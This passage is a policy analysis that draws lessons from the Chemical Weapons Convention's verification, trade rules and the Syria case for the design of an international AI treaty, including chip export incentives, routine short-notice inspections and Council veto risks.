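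Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have confirmed that members destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, with the last destroyed in 2023. They also visit civilian chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention. American chemical companies supported the convention partly because they would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out. Rules that reserve monitored chips for members of an AI agreement could give AI companies a similar reason to want their countries to join.

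The Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker against what members hide. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return. An AI agreement could make short-notice inspections routine, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American military action, after a nerve-gas attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared weapons. Inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete, and investigators concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's vote until 2021. The evidence was strong and Syria was not a great power, but the veto of its ally Russia was enough to protect it. Under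 the draft AI treaty, the countries with the most to gain from cheating would sit on the Council themselves, so they would not need an ally to protect them.
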